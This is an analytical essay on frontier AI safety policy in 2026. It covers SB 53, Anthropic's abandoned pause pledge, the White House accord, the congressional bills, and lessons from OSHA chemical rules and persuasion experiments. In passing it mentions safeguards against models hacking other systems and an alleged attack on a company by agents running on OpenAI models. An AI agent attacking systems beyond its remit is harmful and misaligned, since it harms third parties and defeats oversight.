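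A dispute in February 2026 shows how vague wording can help a company. According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Clearer wording would have made the accusation easier to prove or dismiss.

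Anthropic has dealt with the problem by writing two documents. It covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls the RSP voluntary. This could protect ambitious promises, because the company can make them in the RSP without risking a fine. The separation also means that California's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks may not help anyone enforce the RSP.

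Competition explains most of the loosening so far better than SB 53 does. Anthropic dropped its pause in version 3.0, eight weeks after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. Anthropic's narrower security standard and the clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also came before the signing.

Companies still have an incentive to weaken their commitments, and it could grow as penalties increase. Lawmakers can reduce it by making weaker commitments harder to adopt. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any significant change to its framework within 30 days, which at least prevents it from weakening the framework without public notice. The EU's approach is stronger because the Commission can object to an inadequate framework even if the company follows it fully.

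### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump that appears under two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary accord between Trump and six AI firms, and Amodei refers to the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Both reports cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, and the two names almost certainly refer to the same document.

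The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to independent assessments and to a board committee that would review progress. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* noted that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

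Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, published a more favourable view. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered.

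In December the government made the accord more precise. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that the White House's AI task force and the companies had agreed on deadlines:

- **31 December 2026:** set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators
- **31 January 2027:** put internal controls in place and establish independent committees to review compliance

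The deadlines are supposed to be binding, but nobody has explained what will happen to a company that misses one. They still improve the accord, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether each company has hired an evaluator. Checking whether the evaluator has enough access will take longer. The companies have agreed to put people and procedures in place, but the accord, like most of the state laws, doesn't require them to reach any particular level of safety.

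### A standards body and the Dumfries House Principles

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also discussing an industry standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before public release.

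The model for an AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. It works largely because the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join, the authority can fine or expel them, and a government regulator supervises it. An AI body without those powers would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, whose members could perform poorly without penalty.

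Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding what they are. His objection is serious because testing can cost a small company a much larger share of its revenue than a large one. Lawmakers could partly address it by exempting developers of less capable models and giving the public a say in how the body sets its standards.

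The Dumfries House Principles, published in early December, are much vaguer. King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, then drafted the ten principles. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed. They agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control, but it is unclear whether the principles bind them to anything.

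It would be very hard to show that a company had broken such a principle. Every developer already claims to want safe and honest models. The principles could still matter if a government later based a law on them. But in practice they demand less than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which at least required each company to publish a framework by a certain date.

### The bills before Congress

The three main proposals in Congress would give the federal government more power over frontier developers than any state has under its own law. According to the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, so all three would set minimum requirements.

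| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm their models do, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

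The difference between blocking a model and approving it matters when the evidence is uncertain. If the government has to show that a model is dangerous to block it, the company can go ahead despite an ambiguous test result. If the company needs approval first, the same result can hold the model back. Requiring approval is therefore like the first version of Anthropic's policy, except that someone else makes the decision.

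The FRONTIER Act would be binding but imprecise. It would let a regulator stop a model before Congress had settled how safe a model must be, so companies wouldn't know what to aim for and a weak regulator could approve everything. The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three, but most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a detailed rule written now could easily be out of date by the time it took effect.

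None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would normally need President Trump's signature, and according to Duball he still opposed federal legislation in September.

### What dropping the pause cost

In November 2026, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the dropped pause commitment and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, by the organisers' count, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

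The signatures are a poor measure of the damage from dropping the pause alone, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they probably had different complaints. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the debut, but they were calling for a ban on AI that improves itself. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to such AI.

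Investors don't seem to have minded the broken promise or the later delay in training. The loss of trust matters more among safety researchers and employees, on whom a voluntary policy mostly depends. If they come to expect Anthropic to rewrite any promise that becomes too burdensome, they have less reason to organise their work around the next one.

GovAI saw another drawback in the change. If a company stopped work because it couldn't make a model safe, governments would have an unusually credible warning, because the company would be giving up money by stopping. A Risk Report in which a company admits to a high risk but carries on is much easier to ignore. GovAI was less troubled by the change than some critics, partly because it had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

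Anthropic's defence is that the old promise made sense only if others made it too. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company has since delayed its next model, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and begun moving more than 100 others there, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These steps suggest that it did not abandon caution along with the promise.

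The defence is fairly convincing about Anthropic's intentions in late 2026, but a voluntary six-week delay doesn't replace the promise the company gave up. The delay shows what Anthropic's current leaders will do when competitors have just endorsed a slowdown and investors approve. The old promise was supposed to hold when leaders were under pressure to go ahead.

GovAI also argued that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since answered much of that criticism by proposing legislation, although his proposals can't protect anyone until Congress acts.

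Amodei writes that Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In 2023, the condition for a pause was that the company's safeguards fell short of its written requirements, which an employee or auditor could have checked. The condition now depends on what the company's leaders believe. Anthropic could make it easier to check, without promising to pause alone, by publishing the criteria for acceptable risk that the EU's code requires it to write.

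## When demanding standards are dismissed as unrealistic

Karnofsky wanted Anthropic to drop its implied promise to pause for another reason: he feared that companies would leave such promises in place until they had to act on them, then call the whole policy ridiculous and throw out the useful parts too. Many campaigners, by contrast, believe that asking for a great deal makes a smaller request easier to accept.

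Strict demands could both backfire and help more moderate groups. A group that demands a worldwide halt to AI development might lose influence with lawmakers while making another group, which asks only for outside audits, look moderate. The best evidence that strict demands can backfire comes from American limits on toxic chemicals, and the evidence that they help other groups comes mostly from psychology experiments.

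### Strict limits on a few chemicals

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a dangerous chemical employers may allow in workplace air. By 1981, after ten years, it had regulated only 23 health hazards. A government research institute had recommended more than thirty new or lower limits that OSHA hadn't addressed. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, the policy analyst John Mendeloff argued that OSHA had set so few limits partly because it made each one so strict.

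OSHA usually looked for the strictest limit that would survive in court, and typically cut exposure by 90 to 95 per cent. The last part of such a cut costs the most. A very strict rule also needs more evidence, so it takes longer to write, and companies are more likely to sue over it. The only major OSHA rule that industry hadn't challenged, a 1977 limit on acrylonitrile (a chemical used to make plastics), stopped short of what was technically possible.

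Officials may also prefer no rule to an extreme one. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", whatever the cost. For a chemical that causes cancer, that could mean allowing no emissions. The agency didn't want to ignore the law or shut down an industry, so it put off limiting vinyl chloride for almost three years after learning that the chemical caused cancer in people.

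Mendeloff suggested that an agency might do more good with five rules a year that each halve exposure to a different chemical than with one rule that cuts exposure by 95 per cent. Suppose each chemical kills 100 workers a year and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. The strict rule saves 95 lives a year and the five moderate ones save 250. Even two moderate rules would save 100, slightly more than the strict one. But if the agency writes moderate rules no faster than strict ones, each moderate rule saves 45 fewer lives a year than a strict one would.

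The argument therefore depends on whether easing the rules would have led to more of them. Mendeloff admitted he had much weaker evidence for this than for the general idea. He developed the general idea into a book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation* (1988).

In *Reorienting OSHA*, Shapiro and McGarity blamed other causes for OSHA's slow rulemaking. OSHA had completed only 24 rules on specific substances in 17 years, but no American health and safety agency had regulated more than three controversial chemicals in a single year. OSHA had too few scientists, and its leaders changed often. The companies it regulated also saved money for every year they delayed a rule. A drug company, by contrast, wants a quick decision because it can't sell a new medicine until the government approves it. The MONITOR Act, now before Congress, would put AI developers in the same position as the drug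 company.

OSHA later tried to regulate many chemicals at once, with less analysis of each. In 1989 it lowered its limits for 212 chemicals and added limits for 164 more. Industry groups and unions both sued, and an appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), the court found that OSHA hadn't shown in enough detail that each limit would remove a significant risk and that each industry could meet it. Most of OSHA's limits had not changed since 1971, according to its *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014).

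With its 1989 rule, OSHA did roughly what Mendeloff had recommended, but the courts still stopped the rule. This is evidence that strictness was not the main obstacle.

### The benzene case

The requirement to show a significant risk came from an earlier case about benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit feasible for industry. OSHA never asked for comments on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

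The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. The main opinion held that a safe workplace doesn't have to be free of all risk. OSHA first had to show that the old limit probably left workers with a significant risk, though it didn't have to show this with anything close to scientific certainty.

A court rejected OSHA's first benzene limit for lack of evidence, not because 1 part per million was too demanding. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) records that the agency adopted the same limit seven years later. This time it had more data and a fuller analysis, and the limit survived, according to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016). OSHA expected 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at that limit, and it went no lower only because it doubted that industry could.

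The delay probably led to deaths. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, a study from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimated that exposure above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 deaths from leukaemia. The court's decision wasn't responsible for all of them. About 370 of the roughly 10,000 workers concerned were breathing more than the old limit of 10 parts per million, so a stricter limit might not have protected them.

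AI companies and regulators also have to settle who must prove what. Anthropic spent months unable to show whether its models' biological risk was low or high. A law that requires proof of safety would block a model in that position, while a law like the one the court described would allow it. Karnofsky now thinks METR's original proposal for scaling policies overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. The benzene case suggests that supporters of a demanding rule may gain more by collecting evidence than by asking for less. But OSHA took nine years to collect its evidence, and AI developers release new models every few months.

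### Strict rules and distant goals

These chemical limits were binding, so they are weak evidence about ambitious targets. But before OSHA made 1 part per million compulsory, it published voluntary guidelines that recommended the same level wherever possible. The lawsuits began when employers had to comply. The guidelines had avoided that fight, but thousands of workers were still breathing more than the recommended level in 1978.

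The legal scholars James Henderson and Richard Pearson argued in a 1978 article on the limits of "aspirational commands" that the law can't easily make people pursue an ideal they don't share. A reluctant company or official can appear to comply without really trying, and a court will struggle to tell this from an honest attempt.

People who dislike a strict rule have a reason to attack it, because they can't neglect it as they could a distant goal. A company that wants to publish an ambitious target for protecting its model weights therefore probably has little reason to worry about repeating OSHA's history, but a lawmaker who wants to enforce the same target with a large fine has more.

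### Large requests before small ones

In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked American students to spend two hours taking a group of young offenders to the zoo. They first asked some of the students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Half of the students who refused this larger request agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 17 per cent of those asked only about the zoo. Psychologists call this use of a larger first request the door-in-the-face technique.

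The researchers ran three experiments to find out why it worked. The table gives the percentage of students who agreed to the zoo trip.

| What the student heard first | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 17 | 32 | 33 |
| **The large request, from the same person** | 50 | 56 | 54 |
| **A description of the large request, without having to refuse it** | 25 | | |
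| **The large request, from a different person** | | 11 | |
| **Another small request, from the same person** | | | 33 |

Cialdini and colleagues concluded that people feel they should give way when the person asking has given way. If the large request had worked only by making the zoo trip look small, it should have worked about as well when a different person made it. But only two of 19 students agreed to the trip in that case, compared with six of the 19 who were asked only about the trip. The groups are too small to establish that a large request from someone else does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

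The basic result has held up well. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the first experiment in Germany in 2021 with several times as many people. As in the original, about half of those who refused the large request agreed to the small one, a higher share than among those who heard only the small one. However, when Thomas Feeley and colleagues reviewed 35 years of studies in 2012, they found that the technique reliably gets more people to say yes, but its effect on whether they follow through was small and not statistically significant.

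The technique therefore fits a senator who proposes a strict bill, loses and returns with a milder one, but not campaigners who demand a pause while somebody else proposes audits. Lawmakers also have months to think and lobbyists to advise them, whereas the students had to answer a stranger on the spot.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same but varied whether the other group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

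Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

That distinction matters for AI safety because most people who call for a pause make a radical demand but use ordinary tactics, such as signing letters and giving speeches. The experiments suggest such a demand does little to help moderates. They also give no reason to think it discredits the whole movement, which is what many moderates fear.

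The experiments measured how people felt about organisations just after reading about them. A legislator deciding whether to require audits may care more about the cost to local companies than about which campaigners seem reasonable. Years of news about a radical group could also affect people differently from a short description.

### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk also signed, then announced a new AI company, xAI, four months after the letter was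 published.

The companies dismissed the demand, but its authors and supporters don't seem to have lost their standing. Later that year the British government chose Bengio to lead the *International AI Safety Report*. But some of the best-known supporters were already famous scientists, and less established people may have suffered more without anyone recording it.

Smaller requests did much better. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The White House commitments followed in July and the first safety frameworks in the autumn. We would expect this if the letter had made moderate measures look reasonable. But ChatGPT had become hugely popular only months earlier, so governments would probably have taken an interest in AI safety even without the letter.

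The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were far too weak. He called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. The six-month pause was moderate by comparison, but the companies still refused it.

### SB 1047 and the bill that replaced it

California's SB 1047 came closer to success. State senator Scott Wiener proposed it in 2024 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, pay for yearly outside audits, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

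The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost instead of how people would use them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His objections concerned the bill's aim more than whether companies could comply. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

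This sequence resembles the door-in-the-face experiments, since the same senator asked for a lot, lost, and came back with a smaller request. Newsom may have found it harder to refuse a second time. But by 2025 most leading developers had already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them had become easy to obey. SB 53 might have passed even without SB 1047.

The rejected parts of SB 1047 have returned in other legislation. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires yearly independent audits, and all three of the main bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. A governor's veto in one state delayed these ideas by about two years but didn't discredit them. If Wiener had started with a bill as mild as SB 53, lawmakers elsewhere would have had fewer worked-out provisions to borrow.

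### A security level that nobody can reach

In 2024 the research institute RAND published five security levels for protecting model weights. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND considered the fifth level impossible for now and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

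Companies have taken RAND's scale seriously even though nobody can meet its highest level. Google DeepMind uses it to describe the protection it recommends for its models, and Anthropic cites it. The scale is useful even to a company far below the top, because the lower levels show what to do next. RAND also said openly that the highest level was out of reach, so a company's failure to reach it doesn't discredit the scale.

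RAND's scale and Anthropic's old policy both included protection against state-backed attackers, a standard far beyond what companies could do. RAND's scale attached no consequence to missing it. The standard caused much more trouble inside Anthropic because missing it could have meant a consequence as severe as a pause, and Karnofsky described how the work lost its urgency.

But no company has promised to reach RAND's fifth level by a particular date. Developers can respect the scale and quote it in their policies but still leave their weights exposed to the strongest attackers, the kind of neglect Henderson and Pearson would have expected.

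### The change of opinion in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for things the companies had refused in 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call.

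OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) noted that it now backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Musk wanted rival companies, including several in China, to test one another's models before release.

The change has limits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" without agreed ways to measure safety and a duty to fix the problems it reveals. The Trump administration still doubted that AI was as dangerous as the companies warned.

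In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. But he does want companies to slow down at the stage he considers most dangerous.

Slowing down and pausing can be similar in practice. The longest wait Amodei proposes before companies use a new model to help build the next one is 90 days, about half the length of the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. The 2023 pause would have stopped the training of more powerful models, whereas Amodei's wait would restrict only how companies use a new model. But the wait would apply to each new frontier model, so it could total more than six months over several years.

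Years of campaigning for a pause may have made this proposal seem moderate. The companies also had newer reasons to change their minds. AI had begun to speed up their research, and in July agents running on OpenAI's models had allegedly attacked another company. These developments could have persuaded Amodei and the others even if nobody had asked for a pause.

### Who decides what is realistic

Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that governments will find it much easier to require safety measures that AI developers already take than measures that none of them takes. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a measure is feasible and won't slow the industry too much. He wants companies to adopt as many useful measures as they can so that laws can later require them.

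American state laws mostly fit this description. Companies were publishing frameworks before California made them compulsory. The European Union's code of practice fits less well, because it commits companies to proceed only if they find the risk from a model acceptable. One of Karnofsky's critics cited the code as a counterexample to his claim that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause. The code went beyond companies' existing practice, since no developer had shown that it would stop, but many had already promised something similar in Seoul.

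This is an argument for making ambitious promises, even ones a company may later regret. If Anthropic and others had promised only what they were sure to deliver, European officials would have had less to write into the code. Karnofsky partly agrees, so he kept the demanding safeguards in Anthropic's policy as recommendations for the whole industry. A recommendation gives lawmakers the same text as a promise, but not a company's assurance that it can comply.

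Other critics objected that Karnofsky treats political will as outside Anthropic's control, when the company can influence it. One wanted Anthropic to tell the public plainly that a pause is possible and desirable. On this view, a company that calls a pause unrealistic helps make it unrealistic, because lawmakers rely on the industry to tell them what is feasible. The campaign against SB 1047 is good evidence that companies try to influence policymakers' decisions.

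Karnofsky replied that political will for slowing AI had been much weaker than he had hoped, and that he had seen even less support for an immediate pause than for rules that depend on what a model can do. He also expected that a company pausing alone to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its competitors attract money and staff.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly tested that prediction, and investors didn't seem to think the company was deluded. But the heads of its main competitors had already endorsed a slowdown. Anthropic might have had a very different reception if it had stopped for a year in 2024.

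If Karnofsky is right about policymakers, companies have a lot of control over the law. AI developers could avoid a requirement to secure their weights by never building the necessary systems, just as carmakers could delay California's early pollution rules by not developing the technology to meet them. Governments can reduce this control by paying for their own research on safeguards or by letting independent evaluators judge what is feasible.

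Karnofsky's view fits American law up to early 2026 better than his critics' view does. His critics can better explain how quickly the idea of slowing down became respectable once company leaders supported it, although growing evidence of danger also contributed. The bills in Congress will be a harder test for both views. A law requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model would go well beyond what any leading developer does now. If Congress passes such a law only after the largest developers agree to it, the critics will have a strong case that companies had been helping to decide what was realistic.
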